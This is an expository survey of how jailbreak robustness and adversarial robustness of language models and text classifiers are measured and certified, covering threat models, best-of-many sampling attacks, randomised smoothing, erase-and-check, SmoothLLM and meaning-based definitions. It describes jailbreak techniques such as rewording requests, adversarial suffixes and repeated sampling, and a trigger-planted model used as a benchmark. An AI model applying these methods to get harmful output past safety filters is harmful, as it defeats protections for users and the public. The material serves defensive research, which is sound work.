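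With an equal number of tries, attacks on defence B succeed no more often than attacks on defence A, but this doesn't show that defence B is better, because each defence faced a different attacker. Nobody tested defence A against rewordings, or defence B against a string of tokens computed with a copy of the model. Either defence could fail completely against the other paper's attack. If the papers published the result of every try, a reader could convert a success rate for one try into a rate for 100, but could not use results for added tokens to calculate how a defence would do against rewordings.

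Image researchers can still order results at different bounds. Every change of at most 4/255 is also a change of at most 8/255, so a model's true error rate at the larger bound is at least its rate at the smaller one. The two text attackers' rates of 5% have no such order, because each attacker can do things that the other cannot.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival on Llama 2, an open model. The rival method searched for a string of tokens and then got one answer per request, while the study's own method varied the settings that control randomness, collected 392 answers per request and kept the most promising one. If a single answer has even a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers will include at least one harmful answer about 98% of the time.

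Chouldechova and colleagues then sent harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model. With 50 answers per request and a high randomness setting, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The study from which they took the requests had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of a sophisticated attack's apparent power may come from the number of tries.

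Robustness results also depend on which requests are used. The same collection contained ten requests about political activities that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly violate the rules for one request and clearly would not for two, while the other seven were borderline. Judges also make errors, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that language models used as judges fail to measure robustness reliably.

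Their remedy is a threat model that states a criterion for harmful output, the population of requests the test is meant to represent, and the conditions under which the attacker works. This answers the complaint that papers leave out what readers need to know, but not the complaint of Rando and colleagues, who want a shared limit on attacks. Papers A and B could each state all three parts perfectly and still be about different attackers.

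### Smaller problems, and the case against them

Rando and colleagues accept two reasons for research on attacks, and want each paper to state which one applies. The first is to expose a danger in a real product. Researchers may then attack a loosely defined target, since it is useful to know that a model can be manipulated even if nobody can measure the harm precisely. The second is to advance scientific understanding, for which they recommend formal sub-problems that serve the same purpose as the norm bound did for images.

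Schwinn and colleagues propose, for example, testing only whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which software can detect much more easily than harm in general. They also suggest training a model to withhold a key unless the input contains a hidden trigger. Because the researchers planted the trigger, they know a successful input exists, so if an attack doesn't find one, the attack is inadequate. This restores the check that researchers lose with ordinary chatbots.

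Both proposals make the attacker's goal exact, but neither limits the attacker's input. On capabilities, Schwinn and colleagues ask for open models, shared software and public leaderboards. These would make results easier to reproduce but would not limit how far a text may change. Rando and colleagues mention possible limits, such as a prefix of fixed length or a bounded change to a sentence, and observe that the field has largely avoided them.

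There is a good reason to avoid bounded threat models, since real attackers are unbounded, and one might say that researchers have finally left a toy problem for the real one. Rando and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer that a field which cannot make progress on carefully scoped problems has little hope of progress on broader and vaguer ones. That inference is weaker than it looks, because a scoped problem can be harder than the real one in some respects. Carlini conceded in his talk that the image problem may have been too hard, since the attacker had full access to the model and could alter every pixel, and he advised his audience to choose problems that do not include this one. A company that can hide its model and block suspicious users faces a more limited attacker and may defend itself better.

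Schwinn and colleagues raise the related worry that simplified problems widen the gap between research and real attacks. Image defences that did well within a norm bound failed against changes of colour or weather. Rewording requests politely or in the past tense jailbroke most of the leading language models of the time, and people found these weaknesses where automatic attacks had not. A real product also has filters and monitoring around the model, which a test of the model alone leaves out. They reply only that sub-problems should complement work on whole systems and that not every study has to address everything. The history of the norm bound supports the objection, since its solutions had not carried over to more realistic attacks by 2018. Neither group tested whether we could learn much about defending against weapons instructions from a defence against slurs, and the question remains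 open.

They also discuss reasons for optimism. Defenders can make use of a text's meaning, and classifiers that screen requests and answers have performed well, whereas detectors for altered images mostly failed. Newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues agree that users benefit but object that outsiders can't easily test layered, secret defences. They also think progress has mainly been against the average attack, not the worst one. Schwinn and colleagues list, but don't directly answer, another objection that models improve so fast that solutions to small problems may soon be obsolete.

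### Developments since the two papers

Schwinn and colleagues promised to review their arguments after a year or more and invited critics to take part. No retrospective seems to have appeared by December 2026. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which Schwinn co-wrote, provides some of the infrastructure they asked for. It presents a software toolkit with twelve attacks and a companion package of thirteen judges. It reports that correcting errors in how earlier software handled tokens raised attack success by up to 28% on some models, with the same model, requests and attack method, so a defence tested with the faulty software would have looked stronger than it was.

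The toolkit's developers also explain that they set no distance limit because language models lack a natural analogue of the norm bound. The inputs are sequences of separate tokens, and a realistic attacker controls nearly all of the text. The developers instead record queries, computation and time, which measure the attacker's effort rather than the size of the change.

Later surveys describe a similar situation. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) call the evaluation of jailbreaks fragmented and object that existing frameworks reduce it to a single success rate. Their own definition lets the attacker transform a harmful request in any way. The judge receives the original request, because the transformed one may look too different to reveal what the attacker wanted. Their threat model excludes some means, such as retraining the model, but does not limit the distance between the original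 and transformed requests. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) counts more than 400 papers on attacks and more than 200 on defences from 2023 to 2025, but calls a complete formal account of robustness for text an open problem.

Work on AI agents offers some evidence against this view. According to the abstract of the ICML talk *How (not) to hack AI?*, early studies of hijacked agents tended to specify their threat models badly, and newer tests set better requirements for the attacker. This suggests that definitions can improve where the harm is a concrete action.

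Willison (2026), a programmer who follows the field closely, reported that a jailbreak had triggered US government action in June 2026 that took models from the AI company Anthropic offline. Anthropic classed the jailbreak as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its model Claude Mythos. These statements are consistent because a universal jailbreak is one that works across many or all harmful requests. But someone who took the claim about universal jailbreaks to mean that the model resisted jailbreaks in general could reasonably have felt misled.

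## The view that counted edits give a sound and provable sub-problem

Some researchers still limit the attacker to an artificial but exact number of edits, such as two changed words or 20 added tokens, and prove that no input within that limit can change a model's decision. Like the norm bound on images, the limit does not describe real attackers, but it gives researchers a problem on which they can measure progress.

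Counting edits requires no encoder or judge, and two people who use the same units get the same number. A certificate for three edits also covers two, so results at different limits can be ordered, unlike those for the two defences with a 5% success rate. A certificate also covers attacks within its limit that nobody has invented yet.

A language model turns each token into a vector of continuous numbers, called an embedding, and researchers can put a norm bound on embeddings as they do on pixels. So far, the regions they can certify this way are too small to contain a single changed word. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) proves, for small models, that removing a skill has the intended effect on every input in a region around an embedding, but swapping one token for another moves the embedding at least 324 times as far as that region extends. In *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection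 via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), the certified region for a small test classifier is narrower than the average distance between a word and the same word with a letter missing.

### Certificates from lists of synonyms

Early certificates for text came from interval bound propagation, a method that replaces each number in a network with a range and works out the range of the output. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) explain the rules in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. Suppose one unit of a network computes 2*x* − 3*y* + 1, where *x* lies between 1 and 2 and *y* between 0 and 1. The smallest result combines the smallest *x* with the largest *y*, which gives 2 − 3 + 1 = 0. The largest is 4 − 0 + 1 = 5. The next layer starts from the range 0 to 5, and the process repeats through the last layer. If the lowest possible score of the right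 label is still above the highest possible score of every other label, no input in the ranges can change the answer.

For text, the starting ranges have to contain the embeddings of every word the attacker may use. If any word may appear in any place, the ranges cover every sentence of that length and the method proves nothing. In 2019, Robin Jia and colleagues therefore limited the attacker to a short list of synonyms for each word. Such a list also helps preserve meaning, because its author can allow "movie" for "film" and leave out "not" for "now". The certificate does not cover words outside the list. The method also requires a text of fixed length, so it cannot handle insertions or deletions, and Chen and colleagues note that it is difficult to apply to large models.

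Mao Ye and colleagues avoided the second difficulty in 2020 with SAFER, which treats the model as a black box. It randomly swaps words for synonyms in many copies of a text and uses the model's combined answer. RanMASK, a later method by Jiehang Zeng and colleagues, needs no synonym list. It hides randomly chosen words, and its certificate covers replacing a limited number of words with any others. Both are forms of randomised smoothing, which is now the main method for certifying text models.

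### Randomised smoothing, step by step

Consider a detector that labels a request "harmful" or "safe". A program makes many copies of the request and, in each copy, independently replaces each token with a blank with probability *b*. The detector labels each copy, and the smoothed score is the share labeled harmful. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the system flags the request.

The true score is an average over every possible pattern of blanks, and the program can only estimate it from a sample. It therefore uses a statistical lower bound that holds with, say, 99% confidence, so a certificate from smoothing always carries a small, known chance of error. If the detector classifies all of 100 copies as harmful, the lower bound is 0.955. If it classifies all of a million copies as harmful, the bound is 0.999995.

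The proof that a few changed tokens cannot move the score far depends on how much the copies of two texts overlap. Suppose an attacker replaces *d* tokens of a request, and the program uses the same pattern of blanks for the original and the altered text. In some patterns, blanks cover all *d* changed positions. The two copies are then identical, so the detector gives the same answer to both. Each position is blank with probability *b*, so this happens with probability *b*<sup>*d*</sup>. In all other patterns, with total probability 1 − *b*<sup>*d*</sup>, the copies differ and the detector may do anything. In the worst case, it judges every such copy of the original harmful and every such copy of the altered text safe. If the original score is *p*, the altered text's score is therefore at least

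$$p-(1-b^{d})$$

The bound, which Chen and colleagues prove in their study of worst-case robustness, does not depend on which tokens the attacker chose or how long the text is. The certified radius is the largest *d* for which the bound stays at or above the threshold.

If *b* = 0.9, *p* = 0.99 and the threshold is 0.5, the certified radius is 6 tokens. With six changed tokens, *b*<sup>*d*</sup> is 0.531, so the score can fall by at most 0.469, to 0.521. With seven, it can fall by as much as 0.522, to 0.468, which is below the threshold.

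At this masking rate, however, the detector sees on average only 2 tokens of a 20-token request. The table shows how the radius and the amount of readable text change with the masking rate, assuming a constant score of 0.99.

| Tokens masked | Readable tokens out of 20, on average | Copies with nothing readable | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15 | Practically none | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | One in a million | 0 |
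| 75% | 5 | 0.3% | 2 |
| 90% | 2 | 12% | 6 |
| 95% | 1 | 36% | 13 |

A score of 0.99 is not realistic in the last two rows. At a masking rate of 90%, 12% of the copies are blank, so to reach 0.99 the detector would have to judge about nine in ten blank copies harmful. If it judges blank copies safe, the score cannot exceed 0.88, which reduces the radius to 4. Even a score of 0.88 requires the detector to judge every copy with at least one visible token harmful. Long texts do much better, because masking 90% of a 400-word article leaves about 40 words.

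### The worst detector as a knapsack problem

Chen and colleagues derive the same bound in a second way, which also shows that it can't be improved without knowing more about the detector. They use only the detector's score *p* on the original text, then work out how badly the worst detector with that score could do on the altered text.

They treat this as a knapsack problem, which involves filling a bag from a set of items. Each possible masked copy is an item whose weight is the probability that the original text produces it and whose value is the probability that the altered text does. The bag holds the copies that the detector judges harmful. Their total weight must be *p*, and the worst detector makes their total value as small as possible. The total value is smallest when the items with the lowest value per unit of weight go in first. In the fractional version, the last item may go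 in only partly, which corresponds to a detector that gives a score between 0 and 1.

With masking, there are only two kinds of item. A copy that shows at least one changed position can never come from the altered text, so it has weight but no value. These copies weigh 1 − *b*<sup>*d*</sup> in total. A copy that hides all the changed positions is equally likely to come from either text, so its value equals its weight. In the example with six changed tokens, the worst detector fills 0.469 of the bag with copies of the first kind, which add no value. The remaining 0.521 must come from the second kind and adds 0.521 of value, which is the bound found before. Such a detector is possible, so no proof that uses only *p* can give a higher bound.

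The method extends to other kinds of noise. If the program replaces tokens with random ones instead of blanks, a changed token can appear by chance in a copy of the original, so there are more kinds of item to sort. Chen and colleagues prove that, at the same score and noise rate, random swaps never give a smaller radius than masking, except at extreme noise rates. The advantage of random swaps disappears as the vocabulary grows and is already small at 50,257 tokens. For detectors that only answer yes or no, a version without fractions can give a stronger bound, but it takes too much computation for a language model, and none of their results use it.

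### Certified radii for detectors of harmful requests

Chen and colleagues applied this to language models they had instructed to detect harmful requests. They made a million noisy copies of each of 50 harmful requests, and a second model repaired every copy before the detector read it. The proof still holds with this repair step because it treats the two models together as one detector. Computing all the certificates took about two weeks on eight specialised processors.

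With a tenth of the tokens randomly swapped, a detector built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens at any position. Detectors built on three smaller open models averaged between 1.02 and 1.86. To judge how large the radius could reasonably be, Chen and colleagues estimated how many tokens in each request must lose their information before the harmful meaning disappears. For example, if a request needs both a harmful action and a target, removing those two tokens makes it harmless, so a detector that agrees with people should keep its answer for at most one change. These limits averaged 2.12, close to the certified 2.02. Another pair of annotators might count differently, which the study did not measure.

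The radius for suffixes was larger, averaging 6.41 tokens for a detector built on Llama 3 with a quarter of the tokens swapped. The program adds 20 copies of a filler string to the end of the request and applies the noise to everything after the request's first ten tokens. The radius counts how many tokens an attacker may replace in that padded region, not how many they may append, so it does not guarantee protection against every suffix of six tokens. Chen and colleagues point out that a true certificate for suffixes must hold at every length up to its radius. For example, a defence that deletes the last two tokens of every message would defeat any suffix of exactly two tokens but could still fail against a suffix of one.

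### Why the bound is weak

These radii depend on a very low threshold. If a program masks a tenth of the tokens, even a perfect score of 1 guarantees only 0.1 after one change, 0.01 after two and 0.001 after three. A threshold of 0.5 would rule out any certificate. Chen and colleagues used 0.000046, so the system flags a request if about one in 22,000 noisy copies looks harmful. At a threshold of 0.01, the mean radius for masking fell from 1.64 to 0.89 tokens, and at 0.1 it was zero. (These means cover three of the detectors.)

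They chose the threshold by running ordinary requests through the detector. When the detector judged none of 100,000 noisy copies harmful, the 99% upper bound on the true share of harmful verdicts was 0.000046. But they used the same requests to set the threshold and to check it, so they make no claim about how often the system would refuse harmless requests from other people. A low threshold also requires checking many copies of each message. A service that checked only 100 would usually see no harmful verdicts for an attacked request whose score is just above the threshold.

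This problem is smaller for images. With random noise on pixels, a score of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5 can already give a large radius, because the noisy copies of two similar pictures overlap heavily. In text, the masked copies that two versions share have a total probability of only *b*<sup>*d*</sup>, where *b* is the masking rate and *d* is the number of changes. For three changes at a masking rate of 10%, that is 0.1%.

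Masking more tokens increases the overlap but removes the words that make a request harmful. If a request depends on two critical tokens, both are masked in a share *b*<sup>2</sup> of the copies, and a detector that goes by meaning should judge those copies safe, so its score is at most 1 − *b*<sup>2</sup>. Chen and colleagues measured the effect by repeating each request up to five times, which should make the harmful meaning much harder to remove. Their estimate of the reasonable limit rose from 2.12 to 14.60 tokens, but the best radius that random swaps could give at a noise rate of 25% rose only from 2.10 to 7.96.

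They see two ways forward. One is to learn more about the detector than a single score, such as its scores on several related texts, which would rule out many of the hypothetical worst-case detectors. The other is to use noise that leaves important words unchanged, but they consider a practical and provably tight certificate for such noise an open problem.

### Insertions and deletions

The masking certificate uses Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts differ. Hamming distance is defined only for texts of equal length and can be much larger than the edit distance. "Now the drug is safe" and "the drug is safe now" differ at all five positions, but deleting the first word and inserting it at the end takes only two edits. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) proves that the edit distance between texts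 of equal length never exceeds the Hamming distance. A certificate for two edits therefore covers every text that a certificate for two replacements covers. It also covers texts with one inserted word, which no certificate that counts only replacements can cover.

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) solves this for text classifiers by deleting random words instead of masking them. If the attacker inserts a word and the program deletes it, the original text could have produced the same copy. The argument is the same as for masking. With a deletion rate *q* and *r* edits of any kind, no label's score can change by more than 1 − *q*<sup>*r*</sup>. The leading label could lose that much and the second could gain it, so the answer is safe if the gap between them is at least twice that amount. For *q* = 0.9 and scores of 0.95 and 0.05, the gap is 0.9. Five edits can close a gap of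 at most 0.82 and six can close 0.94, so the certified radius is 5 words.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on five collections of English texts and compared it with RanMASK. They trained the classifier on texts with deleted words and used 4,000 copies per certificate at 95% confidence.

| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with CERT-ED | Median radius, CERT-ED (edits) | Median radius, RanMASK (replacements) |
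|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 | 7 |

Two methods can certify the same radius but cover very different numbers of texts. On satirical news, the certified set contained up to 10<sup>10</sup> times as many texts as RanMASK's at the same accuracy. Accuracy fell most on film reviews, and Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a single word such as "not" can decide whether a review is positive. Results were best on long texts with evidence spread over many words. A spam message is still spam after six edits, so an edit bound suits spam detection much better than a question about whether a drug is safe.

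Abad Rocamora and colleagues use no random copies. They calculate a limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how much one character edit can change the gap between two labels' scores. If the gap is 5 and one edit can change it by at most 2, two edits cannot close it, so the radius is 2 characters. The method runs the model once, and its guarantee is certain rather than probabilistic. It verified correct answers for 38.80% of news texts against one character edit and 13.93% against two, and was at least 10,000 times as fast as earlier methods. It works only for a simple type of network, and multiplying the constants of successive layers overstates the effect of an edit. The median radius of 2 words in CERT-ED already covers any single character edit, since adding or removing a space alters at most two words.

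Several recent papers focus on reducing the computation that certification requires. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces the roughly 2,000 model runs that smoothing needs for each input with a proxy that takes less computation, and applies this to the CERT-ED certificate for insertions. But the proxy wrongly approves some inputs, and its guarantee holds on average over inputs instead of for each one. *CluCERT* (2025) filters the input first and computes the radius on what remains. The radius therefore applies to changes in the filtered text, and what it implies for the text an attacker sends depends on the filter.

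Other work applies the same counted bounds to new systems. *CertMoE* (2026) certifies language models that send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, and counts replaced tokens. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) does the same for models that analyse computer programs. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) certifies a detector of harmful requests by keeping a fixed number of randomly chosen tokens, so that no copy is blank. It separates content tokens from those that only give the prompt its structure, and its radius counts changes to the content tokens. If the method keeps 2 of 20 content tokens and the attacker changed 6, the chance that both kept tokens are unchanged is 91/190, or 48%. Keeping fewer tokens raises this chance but gives the detector less information, which is the same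 conflict as with masking.

### Erase-and-check

A different kind of certificate applies to harmful requests with added text. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed a procedure called erase-and-check. A filter checks the whole input, then the input without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a set number. If the filter flags any version as harmful, the procedure rejects the input.

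If an attacker adds at most 20 tokens to a request and the procedure erases up to 20, one of the resulting versions is exactly the original request. So the procedure rejects the attacked request whenever the filter flags the original, whatever tokens the attacker added. The certified detection rate therefore equals the filter's ordinary detection rate on unattacked harmful requests, which was 92% on 520 requests for a filter built on Llama 2 and 100% on 120 requests for a small classifier trained for the task.

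How many checks the procedure needs depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a suffix of up to 20 tokens, it needs 21 checks, one for the full input and one for each length. If the attacker may insert one unbroken block of up to 3 tokens anywhere in an input that is then 23 tokens long, it has to try 23 + 22 + 21 blocks and the full input, which makes 67 checks. If the 3 tokens may be in separate places, it has to try every way of removing up to 3 of the 23 tokens:

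$$1+23+253+1771=2048$$

The same count is about 619 billion for 20 separate tokens in an input of 40. With the small classifier, Kumar and colleagues measured an average time per request of 0.32 seconds for up to 2 separate tokens, 4.59 seconds for up to 4 and 28.11 seconds for up to 6. They knew of no attack that scattered its tokens this way and included the case to show that the method could cover it.

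Erase-and-check certifies longer suffixes than a majority vote because it needs only one harmful verdict to flag a prompt. If the suffix had 11 tokens, 11 of the same 21 versions would still contain part of it, and those 11 are a majority. Kumar and colleagues prove that such a vote cannot certify more than 10 tokens.

Under this rule, the procedure rejects a harmless request if the filter wrongly flags even one version of it. With the Llama 2 filter, the procedure accepted 97% of 520 harmless requests when it erased up to 20 tokens from the end. Accuracy fell faster when it erased blocks from the middle, and the small classifier did better because its training included fragments of harmless requests. ChatGPT wrote the harmless requests, which were general questions, such as one about the life of Marie Curie, and few such questions contain a harmful request. "Explain how to make a bomb shelter"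 does contain one, and erasing its last word produces a version that the filter ought to reject. The procedure's accuracy on requests like this may be much lower than 97%.

### What SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes

The best-known smoothing defence for chatbots has a weaker guarantee than these certificates. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that randomly changing 10% of the characters in the gibberish suffixes produced by automatic attacks cut the attack success rate on two open models to below 1%. SmoothLLM therefore makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and has the chatbot answer all of them. It classifies each answer as harmful or harmless and returns one from the majority group.

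Robey and colleagues give a formula for the probability that this stops an attack. If the attack fails on each copy with probability 0.8, it fails on at least five of ten copies with probability 99.4%. But the 0.8 depends on an assumption they call *k*-instability, which is that the attack fails if at least *k* characters of its suffix are changed and succeeds if fewer are. They calculate how often the random changes hit at least *k* characters of the suffix, using *k*, the lengths of the prompt and the suffix, and the share of characters changed.

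A certificate such as the one for masking covers every altered text within the radius, however the attacker produced it. SmoothLLM's guarantee covers only fragile attacks, and nobody can check whether an attack that doesn't exist yet will be fragile. Robey and colleagues describe fragility as a simplifying assumption that their experiments support. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested it on gibberish suffixes and on jailbreaks in ordinary language, and found that the success rate falls gradually as more characters are changed and does not drop to zero at some *k*. It proposes a weaker assumption, that an attack still succeeds with at most a small probability after *k* changes. This fits the measurements better, but the guarantee still depends on how the attack behaves.

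*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audits such defences and identifies the assumptions behind each. SmoothLLM requires the harmful effect to depend on a suffix that a few character changes destroy, and erase-and-check, in its simplest form, requires the harmful part to be an unbroken stretch at the end. A harmful request in polite, fluent language has no such part to break or remove, so neither guarantee covers it. The audit also notes that with fewer than six copies, even a unanimous vote does not show with the usual 95% confidence that the true majority agrees.

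The defence doesn't need the assumption. Chen and colleagues applied the knapsack method to random character changes like SmoothLLM's and, without assuming anything about the attack, certified the GPT-4o detector against 3.84 replaced characters on average. That is roughly one short word, far shorter than the suffixes SmoothLLM stopped in its tests.

### When the added tokens change the request

The main objection to all these bounds, as to edit distance, is that they include texts whose right answer has changed. Chen and colleagues show that a suffix doesn't need 20 tokens to make a harmful request harmless, because four can be enough. "Tell me how to make a bomb" becomes arguably harmless when the user adds "Do not answer this". Erase-and-check will certainly reject this version if its filter recognises the original request as harmful, so the guarantee forces a wrong answer. For this reason,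 Chen and colleagues say it is misleading that their own method gives an infinite radius for suffixes under extreme noise.

Defenders of counted edits can answer that the resulting errors are all wrongful rejections. A detector with such a certificate may reject a request that the user has honestly withdrawn, but it won't let a recognised harmful request through because of what follows it. Few users write a harmful request and then take it back, so these errors may be acceptable for a detector, as long as people don't read its certified radius as a measure of understanding. Kumar and colleagues rely on the same asymmetry when they certify only harmful requests, arguing that nobody benefits from disguising a harmless request as a harmful one.

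This answer does not work for tasks in which both kinds of mistake matter. If the task is to judge whether a drug is safe, a certificate for even a one-word edit would prove that the program treats "now safe" and "not safe" alike. The answer also doesn't help users whose requests only begin like harmful ones, such as the one about the bomb shelter.

A small radius reduces the problem for short requests but does not remove it. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o repaired the masked copies before detection, and the average certified radius rose from 1.82 to 2.76 tokens, above the 2.12 that they consider reasonable. They explain that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful request from context even after the words that made it harmful have been replaced. The proof was correct, but part of the gain came from keeping the same answer after the edits had made it wrong. Tramèr and colleagues had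 found the same fault in the certified classifier of handwritten digits.

Counted edits therefore make a sound sub-problem when the right answer is stable within the bound, as it usually is for spam, long news articles and harmful requests with a few tokens changed. The certificate does not establish this stability, so someone has to check it separately for each task. Chen and colleagues, whose bounds are among the strongest for language models, suggest that future certificates may need a measure closer to meaning than the number of changed tokens.

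## The view that a small change must be defined by meaning

Chen and colleagues ask for a measure closer to meaning, as others in research on text have long done. On this view, a robust model gives the same answer to texts that mean the same, however many words differ. The difficulty is that a person or program has to decide which texts mean the same.

### Translation

Machine translation is meant to preserve meaning. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) objected that most earlier attacks on translation programs were judged only by how much the translation changed. By that standard, replacing "he's very adversarial" with "he's very friendly" is a successful attack, although a good translator should translate the two sentences differently. They count an attack only if it keeps the meaning of the source text and destroys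 the meaning of the translation.

To turn this into a number, let *s* be the similarity between the original source text and the altered one, from 0 to 1. Let *q* be the quality of the translation before the attack, measured against a person's translation, and *q′* the quality afterwards. The relative damage is

$$d=\frac{q-q'}{q}$$

or 0 if the translation didn't get worse. The attack succeeds if *s* + *d* is greater than 1, which means that it damaged the translation more than it damaged the source. If the quality falls from 0.60 to 0.45, *d* is 0.25. With a source similarity of 0.90 the sum is 1.15 and the attack counts, but with a similarity of 0.70 the sum is 0.95 and it doesn't.

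Michel and colleagues compared three ways of changing three words in a sentence. On one French-to-English model, replacing words without any restriction gave a source similarity of 0.74 and damage of 0.26, a total of almost exactly 1. Restricting each replacement to the ten words with the nearest embeddings gave 0.78 and 0.15. Swapping letters inside words gave 0.87 and 0.24, and only this method consistently had a total above 1 across models and languages. Adversarial training with only unrestricted attacks lowered a Czech-to-English model's score on ordinary sentences from 44.21 to 41.38, while training with only letter swaps lowered it to 43.74. The unrestricted attacks had taught the model to give the old translation for a sentence whose meaning had changed.

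All these figures depend on how the researchers measured *s*. Their definition is based on meaning, but in practice they used chrF, a score that counts the short runs of characters two texts share. They chose it because it agreed with human ratings better than two other automatic scores did. The agreement was moderate, with a correlation of 0.586 on 900 French pairs, where 1 would be perfect. One altered sentence, "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", got a similarity of only 0.54, though a French reader can easily see that it means "It was in July 1969".

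### A human oracle and a bound on embeddings

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, a method for training classifiers, combine meaning with a norm bound. They reason that distortion is hard to measure on tokens, but that most attacks which swap words already limit how far each word's embedding may move. Take a sentence *x* of *n* words and an altered sentence *x′* of the same length. Let *F* be the classifier and *o* the oracle, an ideal judge such as a person. Let *tᵢ* and *t′ᵢ* be the embeddings of the *i*-th word before and after the change. The altered sentence is an adversarial example if

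$$F(x)=o(x)=o(x')\neq F(x')\quad\text{and}\quad\lVert t_i-t'_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\;\text{ for every } i$$

Three conditions require that the model was right about the original text, that the right answer has stayed the same, and that the model is now wrong. The remaining condition limits the straight-line distance each word's embedding can move. If embeddings had two numbers, a move from (0.2, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.1) would have length 0.5, which a bound of 0.5 would just allow. The limit applies to each word separately, so an attacker may change every word.

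The worst fault of embedding distance is that words such as "good" and "bad" often lie close together. The oracle deals with this by ruling out any swap that reverses the right answer, however near the altered text is to the original. But the bound still leaves out most faithful rewordings, since these rarely have the same number of words as the original. The oracle is also only theoretical, because a program that searches for attacks, or trains a model inside such a bound, has no person to ask.

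### Rules that may change the answer

All these definitions require the model to keep its answer. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, consider that too narrow, because a reader who understands a text also notices when the answer should change. They start from an oracle that correctly answers any input belonging to the task and rejects the rest. An oracle for film reviews would label "the movie was not good" negative and reject a recipe. A linguistic rule then turns a text into a set of new texts that the oracle accepts. The rule for simple negation turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", "a bad film" or "it is false that the movie is good", which changes the correct label from positive to negative.

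A model with accuracy *p* on the task is semantically robust to a rule if its average accuracy on the new texts is at least *p* − τ, where τ is a small tolerance. With *p* = 0.90 and τ = 0.05, the model has to reach 0.85. This definition covers failures that a norm bound misses. But it takes an average, whereas the formula for images takes the worst case over all permitted changes, so a model can pass and still fail on 15% of the negated sentences, and an attacker would use those.

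La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested the idea with templates, which are sentences with gaps that a program fills from word lists. They trained 20 small networks of each of four types to label film reviews as positive or negative. All four types were about 90% accurate on ordinary reviews but only 40–48% on templates with simple negation, where guessing gives 50%. The two types they trained for robustness with interval bound propagation did no better than guessing on these templates. BERT, a much larger model that was first trained on a large amount of unlabelled text, reached 79% on negation and 70% on reviews that mix praise and criticism.

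These results are from 2021 and concern models that are not strong by today's standards. Some of the labels may also be wrong. In one template, "This … movie is not … …", the program fills the gaps with a genre, an intensifier such as "extremely" and a negative word such as "bad". The label is always "positive", but many readers would not take "This horror movie is not extremely bad" as praise, so some of the errors counted against the models may be errors in the label.

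### Neighbourhoods of prompts

Work on current language models applies the same idea to prompts, the instructions that a developer or user writes for a model. A rewording that leaves the task unchanged can sharply lower the model's accuracy. Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Magic Words*, present TARE, a method that looks for prompts without this weakness. Let *L(p)* be the average loss with prompt *p*, and *d* a measure of how far two prompts differ in meaning. TARE tries to minimise

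$$L_S(p)=\max_{p'\,:\,d(p,p')\le\rho}L(p')$$

which is the loss under the worst prompt in a neighbourhood of radius ρ. The structure is that of the image formula of Mądry and colleagues, with a neighbourhood of meanings in place of a norm bound.

The formula does not specify the measure *d*. Wan and colleagues write that it can reflect edit distance, the distance between embeddings, or membership in a family of changes such as rephrasing. In practice, a language model writes several rewordings of the prompt and TARE takes the worst. For the instruction "Your task is to count the number of objects", one rewording is "Your job is to tally the number of objects". The worst of a few samples may fall below the true maximum but cannot exceed it, and the neighbourhood depends on what the model generates as a paraphrase.

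A second version, ATARE, learns which parts of a prompt are most sensitive and allows smaller changes there. This makes sense when searching for a good prompt, but it would be a bad threat model because the neighbourhood shrinks where the model is weakest. TARE is meant for accidental rewording, and an attacker has no reason to stay within its radius.

### Did the attacks preserve meaning?

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers published many attacks that replaced words with supposed synonyms, and reported that the replacements preserved meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) checked two of the best known, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, on classifiers for film and business reviews. They asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and proposed a minimum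 average of 4. Earlier surveys had often asked only whether the two texts were similar, and people may say yes even when a one-word difference changes the meaning.

When people rated from 1 to 5 how well the altered texts preserved the original meaning, TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. A grammar checker found new errors in 38% of the altered texts. TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier changed its label from positive to negative. TextFooler's designers would have counted this as a classifier error, but the right label is unclear.

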